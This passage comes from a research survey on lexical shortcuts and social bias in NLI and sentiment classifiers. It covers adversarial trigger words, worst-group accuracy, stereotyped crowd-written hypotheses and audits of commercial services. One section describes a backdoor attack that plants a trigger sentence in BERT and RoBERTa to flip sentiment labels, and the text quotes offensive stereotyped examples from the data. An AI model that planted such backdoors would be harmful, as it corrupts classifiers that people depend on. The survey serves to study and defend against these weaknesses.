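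PMI(*w*, *l*) = log [*p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*l*))].

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the probability that a hypothesis contains word *w* and has label *l*. The fraction is 1 if the word and label are unrelated. It can't exceed 3 when three labels are equally common, as they nearly are in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to each raw count, because a word that occurs only once is always perfectly associated with one label.

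Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,381 SNLI training pairs that contain the word "nobody", of which 2,368 are contradictions. A classifier that labeled every such pair a contradiction would be right about them 99.5% of the time in training, and about as often on a test set from the same source. Wallace and colleagues' search in effect produced thousands more pairs like the 13 exceptions, which contain "nobody" but are not contradictions.

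Wallace and colleagues also found effective triggers without a search, by choosing words with high PMI for contradiction. When they put these words in front of entailed hypotheses, the decomposable attention model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Adding "no" can make a hypothesis look like a denial, which might justify predicting contradiction, but adding "tv" does not.

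Any odd extra word may also confuse a classifier. To control for this, Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, compared triggers with words drawn at random from SNLI. They found the triggers with ESIM and tried them on ELECTRA-small, a newer model. They then trained ELECTRA briefly on 6,000 more pairs, half of which contained triggers.

| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger | Trigger, after extra training |
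|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 92.0% |

On entailed pairs, a random word accounts for 19 points of the 64-point fall, so a tester who tried only triggers would overestimate their effect. On neutral pairs, random words did little harm. The extra training removed the effect of the triggers and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most two points. This is evidence that the model can learn to ignore these words, but not that it stopped relying on other words in a similar way.

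The triggers had little effect on contradictions in either experiment. Verma and Agarwal attribute this to give-away words that most contradictions already contain, which adding a word at the front does not remove. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment mainly when the two sentences share many words, and no single trigger can create that overlap. The results with random words fit the second explanation well. Any new word reduces the overlap, and most of the errors that random words caused were on entailed pairs, which the models usually labeled neutral instead.

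### Negation and worst-group accuracy

A tester can also look for the effect of negation in unaltered text if the test set contains enough of the rare cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups by correct label and by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of the six groups.

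The smallest group, entailed pairs with negation, had only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs (0.7%). Sagawa and colleagues therefore set aside 30% of the data for testing instead of the usual 5%, which should have put about 900 such pairs in the test set. They fine-tuned BERT in two ways, minimising either the average loss, as is usual, or the loss on the worst group.

| Training minimises | Length of training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
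|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Long | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Worst-group loss | Long | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Average loss | Short | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Worst-group loss | Short | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With long training, the second method made almost no difference because the model had learned nearly every training pair in every group, which left little worst-group loss to reduce. Stopping early prevented this, and worst-group accuracy rose by nearly 12 points, but average accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with ordinary short training. A developer who chose among the four models by held-out accuracy would therefore reject the only one that performs well on negation.

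### How far the habits persist

Larger models and newer datasets have not removed the problem. Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of RoBERTa-large on SNLI and picked the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. They then compared the models' accuracy on test pairs with a word's usual label and on pairs with a different label. The models were more accurate on pairs with the usual label. If they had not learned the associations, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁶ trials. This is overwhelming evidence that the models learned the associations, but the probability doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

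Serrano and colleagues then tried to balance the data by giving more weight in training to unusual pairs, such as entailed ones with "nobody". This made thousands of words less predictive of a label, but models trained on the reweighted data were only somewhat less biased. They suggest that the unusual pairs were too few and too similar. There were only 13 exceptions for "nobody", and giving them more weight doesn't add new examples. The reweighting also made some two-word phrases more predictive. Gururangan and colleagues had foreseen a related problem, that if a researcher deletes the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

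New data can help more. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model, in three rounds. A RoBERTa model trained on this data scored only 42.6% and 41.5% on the second and third rounds when it saw the hypotheses alone, so they contained few clues to the labels. But adding the premises helped little, raising the scores to 43.3% and 43.0%. The full model scored 86% on MultiNLI, which suggests that its low scores here came from very hard test pairs rather than poor training data.

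*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again identifies what a classifier can predict without the premise by using a model that is given only the hypothesis.

### Stereotypes in the hypotheses

The same crowd workers who wrote "nobody" into contradictions also drew on stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which hypothesis words were associated with which premise words in SNLI. In neutral pairs, "women" in the premise was associated with "gossip", "husbands" and "bridesmaids" in the hypothesis, and "men" with "engineers" and "thieves". Most of these associations were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Associations with race and nationality were weaker, although "Asian" often appeared with food.

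Some individual sentences are much worse. Given a premise about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, a worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as something that might be true. For a premise about an African American man looking at meat on a rack, the contradiction was that a Black man was in jail.

Gender stereotypes were strongest in neutral hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues think this is because writers asked for something that "might be true" are free to imagine details, and they fall back on stereotypes when they do.

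It is less clear what a classifier learns from such pairs. If it learns anything from a stereotype labeled "neutral", it learns that the premise does not establish the stereotype, and the template tests of inference classifiers count that answer as correct. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but worry that a system might treat every neutral statement as equally likely to be true or false, which would do the most damage to groups that are the subject of harmful stereotypes.

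Another of the workers' habits could better explain the errors in those tests. When a premise gave a person's race or nationality, workers often wrote a contradiction by changing it. If a classifier learns that a change of group means contradiction, and also associates drivers with men, it may predict that "The driver owns a cabinet" contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet." Workers also tended to remove gender when they wrote entailed hypotheses, so a classifier may be less likely to predict entailment when a hypothesis mentions a man or a woman. Retraining a classifier without the pairs in question could test these conjectures.

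Replacing the workers with language models does not solve either problem. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, using nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the new versions, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models repeated themselves far more than people do. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, mostly to contradict the premise. The give-aways were also similar enough to the human ones that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's version.

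The gender stereotypes were similar too. GPT-4's hypotheses associated women with baking and shopping, and men with suits and football. There were exceptions, such as an association between "woman" and "scientist" in entailed hypotheses written by Llama and Mistral. Patterns for race and age were unclear, partly because the language models seldom mentioned race. Proebsting and Poliak do not know how much these patterns harm classifiers trained on the data.

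### Social bias or only a shortcut

Some triggers mention a group, which makes them look like evidence of prejudice. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) changed the search to produce phrases closer to normal English. One of these phrases, "some black women taking the photo last month", reduced ESIM's accuracy from 89.8% to zero when placed in front of entailed SNLI hypotheses.

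This result does not show that the classifier responded to "black" or "women". The phrase contains six other words, and an eight-word trigger from the older search method also reduced accuracy to zero. The phrase adds a claim that the premise does not support, so "entailment" is arguably no longer the right label.

Sharma and colleagues define gender bias as a change in the label when only the gender in the hypothesis changes. A tester could similarly replace "black women" with "white women", "black men" or "people" and leave the other words alone. If accuracy stayed at zero each time, the trigger would be causing errors whichever group was named. But accuracy can't fall below zero, so a trigger this strong could hide a real difference between groups. The tester would need to compare probabilities or use a weaker phrase.

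By this standard, "nobody" and "tv" are shortcuts. The BERT model that called "I am a black woman" negative and "I am an Asian woman" positive showed social bias, even if it learned the association from word counts in the same way. Shortcuts and social bias differ in what the word signals and whether the classifier's response to it is unfair.

A shortcut can harm a group even when it doesn't involve any mention of that group. Ziems and colleagues found that double negatives, a feature of African American English, led RoBERTa to label neutral hypotheses as contradictions. A classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will therefore work less well for some speakers than for others. Swapping identity terms would not reveal this problem, because the sentences need not mention any group.

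Worst-group accuracy applies to both cases without distinguishing them. Sagawa and colleagues also used it for a classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs, with groups based on hair colour and gender. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Blond men, the smallest group, made up less than 1% of the training photographs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) likewise defines groups by negation in MultiNLI and by mentions of gender, race, religion or sexuality in a set of online comments. Whoever chooses the groups has to explain why a low score for one of them would be unjust.

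### Bias planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which biases a test should find in an ordinary classifier, so researchers can plant one and check whether accuracy reveals it. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) trained sentiment models to associate a short sentence praising a male actor with a negative label. They then measured accuracy on ordinary reviews and counted how many positive reviews the models labeled negative after the sentence was added.

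The table gives the results for BERT and RoBERTa when the sentence called the actor "powerful". Each range covers five versions of the model, in which the researchers planted the association at varying strengths.

| | BERT, IMDb | RoBERTa, IMDb | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy before | 91.1% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary accuracy after | 90.5–91.2% | 91.8–92.7% | 89.6–91.2% | 92.4–93.4% |
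| Called negative: same sentence | 100% | 0% once, otherwise 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Called negative: unseen adjective | 24–100% | 0–100% | 3–100% | 0–100% |
| Called negative: paraphrase | 1–13% | 0–16% | 4–24% | 1–42% |

Accuracy usually fell by less than two or three points, and for some versions it rose slightly, so it was not a useful warning sign. Older models sometimes lost more, and one, an LSTM trained on SST, never learned the association.

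Nearly all the published rates for the original sentence are multiples of 1/33, so each seems to come from only 33 reviews. Even if all 33 changed their label, the true rate could be as low as about 91%. Such a small sample would not change the conclusion about accuracy, but it makes the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

The last two rows of the table show whether the models had learned something more general than one sentence. Yavuz and Gursoy first replaced "powerful" with "robust", a word they had not used to plant the association. Many versions still classified every review as negative, but the change to "robust" greatly weakened the effect in others, and planting the association more strongly did not always make it carry over better. They then had a language model paraphrase each review together with the added sentence. For BERT and RoBERTa, most of the effect disappeared,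 which suggests that these models had largely learned specific wording. Some paraphrases may also have lost the praise of the actor, which would lower the rate for a different reason.

An LSTM trained on IMDb behaved differently, with four of its five versions classifying every paraphrased review as negative. The cause could be a very general bias or the paraphrasing itself. Testing paraphrased reviews without the added sentence would help distinguish the two.

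Yavuz and Gursoy say they planted a gender bias against male actors, but they did not test a matching sentence about a woman. A model that reacted to any praise of a "powerful actor" would have produced the same results.

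## Text from real people and audits of commercial systems

Swapping a name or planting a bias can show how a classifier responds to particular words. To learn whether the classifier works equally well for different groups of writers, researchers need texts by members of those groups and a record of what each writer felt or meant.

### The writer and the people mentioned

A sentence can involve several people's feelings. In Mohammad's example, Drew says that Jamie couldn't stop gushing about a new episode of *Game of Thrones*. Jamie evidently liked the episode, but Drew may not have. If a classifier's score changes when a name from another group replaces Jamie's, the classifier may be biased about the people a text mentions. If it misreads messages by members of Drew's group more often than messages by other people, it serves those writers less well.

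These two faults are easy to confuse when the texts come from real people. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers. They replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest" and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools. They report that the tools were 66% more likely to score the "young" version positive. Although older people wrote the sentences, this result concerns the people mentioned in them. Testing whether the tools misread older writers would also require texts by younger writers, and correct labels for both groups' texts.

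The 66% figure, which compares positive labels with neutral ones, also applies to only some of the tools. It comes from a regression with separate terms for different types of tool, and it is the estimate for tools that look words up in a sentiment dictionary and whose developers had not validated them on social media. For otherwise similar tools that learn from labelled examples, the regression multiplies the ratio of 1.66 by 0.59, which gives 0.98, or almost no effect. When Díaz and colleagues analysed the tools one at a time, only four of the 15 were significantly more likely to call the "young" version positive.

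They then trained a classifier of their own on more than a million tweets, labeled by their emoticons. Changing "old" to "young" in 169 sentences raised the number of positive labels by 23. After they removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the increase was only two. Those tweets were therefore the cause, but removing them was almost certain to work because the classifier treated each text as a collection of separate words and could hardly respond to words it had never seen. A developer who fine-tunes BERT can't remove the words' influence this way, because BERT has already learned both from other text.

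### Reviews and posts by men and women

*Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) compared reviews by men and women, using TripAdvisor reviews of English hotels and restaurants written by UK residents. Each reviewer's own rating served as the correct label, so no annotator had to guess what the reviewer thought. Every set had equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings, so differences in how generously men and women rate could not affect the comparison.

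For a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels by both men and women, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. The correlation was always lower for men (0.745 to 0.76) than for women (0.775 to 0.78), even when training sets of the same size were written only by men, only by women or by both, so a shortage of men's reviews in training does not explain the difference. Doubling the training data helped more than matching the gender of the writers.

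Thelwall's *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018) found bias in the same direction in a dictionary-based tool and attributed it to men expressing sentiment less explicitly. If so, men's texts contain less evidence of sentiment, and no classifier could remove the whole gap. The gap would still distort results. For example, a company might conclude that women like a product more than men do when the classifier has missed more of the men's praise.

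Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a much larger study, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*. They used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their mood and can state their gender. The researchers tested dictionaries, fine-tuned models and nine open-weight language models. They counted valence errors, where a classifier labels a negative post positive or the reverse, and salience errors, where it labels an emotional post neutral.

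For the dictionaries and fine-tuned models, valence errors were significantly more common on men's posts in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion. Neither kind of error was significantly more common on women's posts in any of the planned tests. All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. The significance tests treat every post as independent, but the average user wrote about 12, so the *p*-values exaggerate the certainty. The agreement between such different methods is more convincing than the *p*-values, even though they all classified the same posts.

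Smirnov and colleagues also estimated how far the errors could mislead someone who compares two groups. Suppose equal shares of women and men express an emotion, and a classifier misses a share *e* of the women's posts and *e* + *Δ* of the men's. The emotion will then seem more common among women by

*k* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + *Δ*)) − 1.

This figure was above 10% for 48% of the model-mood combinations. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 3.8% for "annoyed" to 23.7% for "excited". By comparison, an earlier study reported a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a Spanish prime minister.

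The formula compares an all-female group with an all-male one, and most real comparisons are less extreme. If a classifier misses 30% of women's posts and 35% of men's, *k* is 7.7%. But if the share of women among the people posting rises from 50% to 60%, the detected emotion increases by only 0.7%. The bias therefore matters most when researchers compare men directly with women, or when the gender mix of the writers changes a lot.

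### Emotion in African American English

Programs that rewrite benchmarks in dialect keep the original labels, but the sentences they produce were not written by people. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, instead collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet by how densely it used features of African American English, such as those in "She a nurse" and "I be out every Friday".

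Twelve annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of which had a high density of dialect features. Three annotators were African American speakers of the dialect, and the other nine did not speak it. The correct labels for the high-density tweets were based only on the three speakers' judgements, while those for the remaining tweets were based on the judgements of all twelve annotators.

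The table shows how often the four best models wrongly detected anger. The ratio is the false positive rate on high-density tweets divided by the rate on the other tweets.

| Model | Average false positive rate for anger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo (based on BERT) | 37% | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |

SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the low-density tweets and 60% of the high-density ones. The ratio between the two rates was higher for GPT-4o mini, but it made far fewer of these errors overall, so its gap in percentage points must be much smaller. It also missed joy four times as often in the high-density tweets. The ratios were only slightly lower for Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini that its developers trained further on more diverse texts, including oral histories.

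Some of this gap depends on how Dorn and colleagues set up the test. They counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo or RoBERTa gave it a score of just 0.05, which tends to produce many false positives, and a higher cut-off could change the gap. Two of the features in the density score are uses of "ass" and of a racial slur that some speakers have reclaimed. High-density tweets therefore contain more profanity, and these two features were more closely associated with the models' labels than with the speakers' labels. Comparing only tweets without profanity would show how much of the gap comes from other features of the dialect. But a label of "anger" is still wrong if the speaker used such a word without anger, whichever word caused the label.

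Dorn and colleagues also found that the models tended to predict more anger in neighbourhoods with a higher share of African American residents, with a median correlation of 0.27. Someone who used tweets to map well-being could therefore mistake dialect for anger. But most of these tweets had no human labels, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in what people wrote.

### Group labels, sample sizes and correct labels

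To compare groups of writers, researchers need to know who belongs to each group. TalkLife users state their own gender, but few platforms ask for it. Thelwall inferred gender from first names and discarded about 70% of the data because the names were too short or ambiguous. This method leaves out people who use pseudonyms or have gender-neutral first names, which are common among Sikhs. Dialect scores don't reliably identify a writer's race, because many African Americans don't write in African American English and some other people do.

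Small groups also make real gaps hard to tell from chance. With an error rate of about 20% and 500 texts per group, the margin of error for the difference in error rates between two groups is about 5 percentage points.

Correct labels are the hardest thing to obtain, because annotators may share the classifier's bias. Suppose 100 tweets in a dialect express no anger, but annotators who don't speak it label 30 of them angry. A classifier trained on labels from similar annotators labels the same 30 angry. It makes no errors when measured against the annotators' labels, but its false positive rate is 30% when measured against what the writers meant. A classifier that correctly found no anger would appear to make 30 errors, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it.

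There is some evidence that this happens. On anger, joy and disgust, the four models that Dorn and colleagues examined most closely tended to agree more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did. The speakers also agreed with one another more about anger, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the others (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the speakers shared an understanding of the tweets. But there were only three speakers, and about a quarter of the high-density tweets had a label from just one person.

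The two sets of tweets had different annotators, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The speakers generally found more emotion than the other annotators did, including more anger. Their labels should therefore have caused fewer predictions of anger to count as false, so the difference in annotators is unlikely to explain the higher false positive rate for anger. This is less certain for disgust, because the speakers found less of it in high-density tweets than the other annotators did.

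Smirnov and colleagues looked for a similar problem with gender. They used 1,001 short descriptions of events by writers who had been asked to recall an emotion such as fear or guilt. Annotators guessed the emotion from each description with the emotion word removed. Their majority choice was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). Classifiers trained on such annotators' labels could inherit the gap. Alternatively, the men's texts may contain fewer clues, making both people and classifiers do worse on them.

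Asking writers to label their own posts avoids annotators' biases, but a TalkLife user may tag a post "furious" when nothing in the text expresses anger. If men do this more often, a classifier will have a higher error rate on their posts even if it correctly identifies every emotion the text expresses.

### Audits of commercial services

Outsiders can test a commercial service without seeing its training data, and some of the best-known results came from journalists. For Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), a reporter typed short statements into Google's sentiment service, which scores text from −1 to +1. "I'm Christian" and "I'm a Sikh" received positive scores, and "I'm a Jew" a slightly negative one. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) lists scores of 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for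 "I'm homosexual".

Google apologised and promised to "correct this specific case" and to build more inclusive algorithms. The statements revealed a fault because none of them expresses a negative opinion, but a handful of sentences can't show how often a service makes such errors. Fixing the reported cases would not necessarily fix similar ones. The commercial services that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2020 labelled statements of this kind neutral, but a later audit found a similar problem with disability.

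Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, tested Google's service and three free tools with ten templates. They filled the blanks with four sets of five terms: clinical terms such as "hearing loss", everyday terms such as "deaf", terms for people without a disability such as "neurotypical", and ordinary adjectives such as "tall". The table gives average scores on the five neutral templates, which include "I have a ___ friend" and "I am a ___ student".

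| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Not disabled | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| VADER | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.70 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Every tool gave lower scores to at least one of the two sets of disability terms, but not always the same one. Google's lower scores were mainly for the clinical terms. On the five templates with emotion words, Google's tool scored the everyday disability terms slightly higher than the ordinary adjectives (−0.06 versus −0.10).

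The clinical terms include "depression" and "attention deficit disorder", so the comparison isn't entirely neutral. Many readers would find it sad that a child has depression, so a mildly negative score for that sentence may be defensible, but a negative score for "I am a deaf student" is not. Separate results for each term are therefore more useful than the average.

Venkit and Wilson also made similar substitutions in real tweets, but did not test Google's service on them. DistilBERT's average score was −0.64 with the clinical terms and −0.47 with the ordinary adjectives. That gap of 0.17 compares with almost 1.5 on the neutral templates. As with the names in film reviews, a single term made much less difference in real text than in the templates.

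### Three services compared

In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models*, Almuzaini and Singh (2022) compared sentiment services from Google, Amazon and IBM. They collected 200 crime headlines in which a man harmed a woman or the reverse, then created 10,000 headlines by swapping the roles and substituting 25 pairs of gendered terms, such as "man" and "woman". Annotators scored the headlines with the genders hidden, so they could not treat male and female attackers differently.

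In the table, the accuracy error is the root mean squared difference from the annotators' scores, and the gender gap is the average absolute difference between the scores for the two versions of a headline. Both use a scale from −1 to +1. The last three rows show ways of combining the services.

| System | Accuracy error | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.561 | 0.059 |
| Amazon | 0.694 | 0.058 |
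| IBM | 0.744 | 0.055 |
| Simple average of all three | 0.630 | 0.044 |
| Combination tuned for accuracy | 0.536 | 0.074 |
| Combination tuned for accuracy and fairness | 0.603 | 0.040 |

Google's service was the most accurate and had the largest gender gap, but the three gaps are so close that their order means little, and three services are too few to establish that accuracy and bias go together. The results for combinations of services are more informative. The combination tuned for accuracy had a lower error than any single service but a gap 25% larger than Google's, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the system with the largest gap.

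All three services made errors about 10 to 14 times the size of the gap. For someone using them to rank crime headlines, ordinary inaccuracy would be the bigger problem. The gap is an absolute average, so it does not show whether a service gave lower scores to headlines about male or female attackers.

Recent audits have paid more attention to moderation than to sentiment. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examines five commercial services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and reports that they flag too much of some kinds of text and too little of others. Dorn and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini and Latimer come closer to an audit of language models sold for emotion detection, but GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and companies can now buy much more capable models. Smirnov and colleagues tested no commercial models because they did not want to send users' private posts to outside companies.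 This is a general obstacle, since researchers often can't share the texts that best represent real writers.

### From a measured gap to a decision

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a measured gap in a sentiment or inference classifier to a decision about a particular person. Motherboard's reporter and the academic auditors chose the texts themselves, and nobody used the resulting scores to hire, refuse or treat anyone. Dorn and colleagues warn about harm in hiring and health care, and Smirnov and colleagues warn about missed signs of distress, but neither study tracked what happened to users.

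The lack of such a case is weak evidence that no one has been harmed. Rejected applicants seldom learn that a classifier scored their answers, and employers have little reason to publish their records. To trace a decision, an investigator would need the original text, the classifier version, the score and the rule that turned the score into a decision. They could then change the group mentioned in the text, run the same version again and check whether the decision changed. To test for unequal accuracy between groups, they would also need to know what each writer meant.

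### When a shared tool closes

An investigator can rerun a test on the same version of a commercial system only if the company still offers it. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, is due to close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 of these papers, used it to study online discussion in 50, used it to filter training data for language models in 29, used it to evaluate such models in 61, and critiqued it in the other 18.

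Results from different years were often not comparable even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number classified as toxic fell by 49%, with about 10,000 prompts changing from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changing the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Someone comparing bias audits from different years could easily mistake the effect of an update for a change in the texts or in the systems that produced them.

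Outsiders could measure the service's biases but not explain them. It flagged African American English too often, but because Jigsaw had not disclosed who labelled the training comments, researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Some developers also used the service both to filter a language model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. A model that had learned the service's errors would then score well, much like the classifier whose labels matched its annotators' on the 30 tweets.

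Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to check some earlier results and to compare new tools on the same texts. But after Perspective closes, nobody outside the company will be able to score new sentences, so researchers will be able to run tests that swap identity terms only when the archive already contains both versions of a sentence.

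They also list ten requirements for a replacement, including version numbers that researchers can cite, published training data and labelling instructions, independence from the systems it evaluates, and funding from more than one institution. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. OpenAI, for instance, offers its moderation model under a single name ending in "latest" and can change the model behind that name. They advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear version numbers until a replacement exists, and to check them against human labels where possible.

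## Whether the tests are reliable and agree with one another

A test built from templates may find that a sentiment classifier favours men, but that result may reverse or disappear if the researcher rewords the templates, picks other names or trains the same model again. Before acting on such a result, a developer needs to know how much of it comes from the classifier and how much from the design of the test.

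### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it with changes that should not matter, such as a synonym or a new random starting point. If researchers test many classifiers, they can express this as

reliability = *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₑ),

where *V*ₜ is the variance in results that comes from real differences between the classifiers and *V*ₑ is the variance that comes from error. A reliability of 0.5 means that error accounts for half of the variation.

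Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) define construct validity in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* as how well an indicator measures an abstract concept. The concept might be unfair treatment of Black people, and the indicator might be a difference in scores between two lists of names. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a sentiment test could find the same gap between "Latoya" and "Katie" every time even if the classifier were only reacting to how rare the names are.

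### Rewording the templates

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded existing templates while trying to keep their meaning. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, added short phrases or put an exclamation mark at the end. They wrote the changes by hand, without looking for wordings that would cause errors in a particular model. A small group of language-processing experts then reviewed the new versions and voted on which to keep.

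For sentiment, they rewrote the seven emotional templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus into 40 new versions. "The situation makes ___ feel ___", for example, became "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation." They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the SemEval-2018 tweets and used a paired *t*-test on each template to check whether the model gave a higher probability of positive sentiment to sentences about men or about women.

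| Result with the original template | Reworded versions | Men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men higher (6 templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (1 template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 reworded versions led to a different verdict from the original. None of the 12 rewordings of two templates changed the verdict, but four of the seven rewordings of "___ found himself/herself in a ___ situation" did.

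The test is more reliable than these figures first suggest. A verdict changes whenever the *p*-value crosses the threshold, so a move from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a disagreement even if the gap hardly changed. Nine of the 13 changes were losses of significance, and only one reversed the direction. Of the 29 reworded templates with a significant difference, 28 favoured men. The finding that this model tends to score sentences about men more positively therefore holds after rewording, although a claim based on a single template would be unreliable.

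The result for natural language inference is more troubling but rests on much less evidence. Seshadri and colleagues used the occupation test by Dev and colleagues, which has one template, and wrote only three new versions of it. Their score was the share of hypotheses about women that the model correctly labeled neutral, minus the same share for hypotheses about men. With the original template the score was −0.114, so the model made more errors about women. When they changed the sentences from active to passive ("A cabinet was owned by a driver"), the score was 0.175, so the model made more errors about men. The three new versions averaged 0.028, so the other two must have averaged about −0.05.

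Dev and colleagues generated about two million pairs from their template, but a large number of pairs does not protect against this problem. Suppose a test has *T* templates with *m* pairs each. The variance of the average result is roughly

*σ*ₜ² / *T* + *σ*ₘ² / (*Tm*),

where *σ*ₜ is the standard deviation between templates and *σ*ₘ the standard deviation between pairs that share a template. Adding more occupations and objects increases *m* and shrinks the second term, but only new templates shrink the first. The standard deviation across the reworded versions was 0.171. If that is typical, a test with one template has a standard error of at least 0.171, which is larger than the original gap of 0.114. Three rewordings are too few to estimate this standard deviation well, but they are enough to show that a single template cannot settle which gender the model treats worse.

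Results on other tasks were no more stable. When Seshadri and colleagues asked a language model to fill in the blank in "___ is [trait]", 22% of positive traits were more strongly associated with men. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the figure to 67%, while replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

All these results come from one base model, which the researchers trained for sentiment on only about 1,200 tweets. A classifier with more training data might give more consistent scores. Some of the rewordings also changed more than the grammar. "I was angry because of his behaviour" blames the man more clearly than "He made me feel angry", so a classifier could reasonably score the two sentences differently, but that alone would not justify a different gap between the scores for men and women.

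### Text marked "White"

Rewording can make a result less certain, but even a consistent result can be misleading. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that many classifiers wrongly labelled text as negative more often when it explicitly mentioned white people, but they do not believe these models are prejudiced against white people.

They used three sets of templates, filling each with terms for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

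- The first set, by Czarnowska and colleagues, has equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage."
- The second consists of neutral job descriptions adapted from Wikipedia, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."
- The third describes a person in a good, bad or neutral light.

They fine-tuned ten models, from RoBERTa to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the film-review sentences in SST with three labels. For each of six groups, they calculated the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model wrongly classified as negative, then subtracted the average share across the groups. They did the same for sentences wrongly classified as positive.

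On the first set, most of the models wrongly called "White" sentences negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly called those sentences positive less often. The pattern on the third set was similar but weaker. On the job descriptions, the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models again called "White" sentences negative too often. The other six had almost no such gap, but every model was significantly less likely to wrongly call a "White" job description positive.

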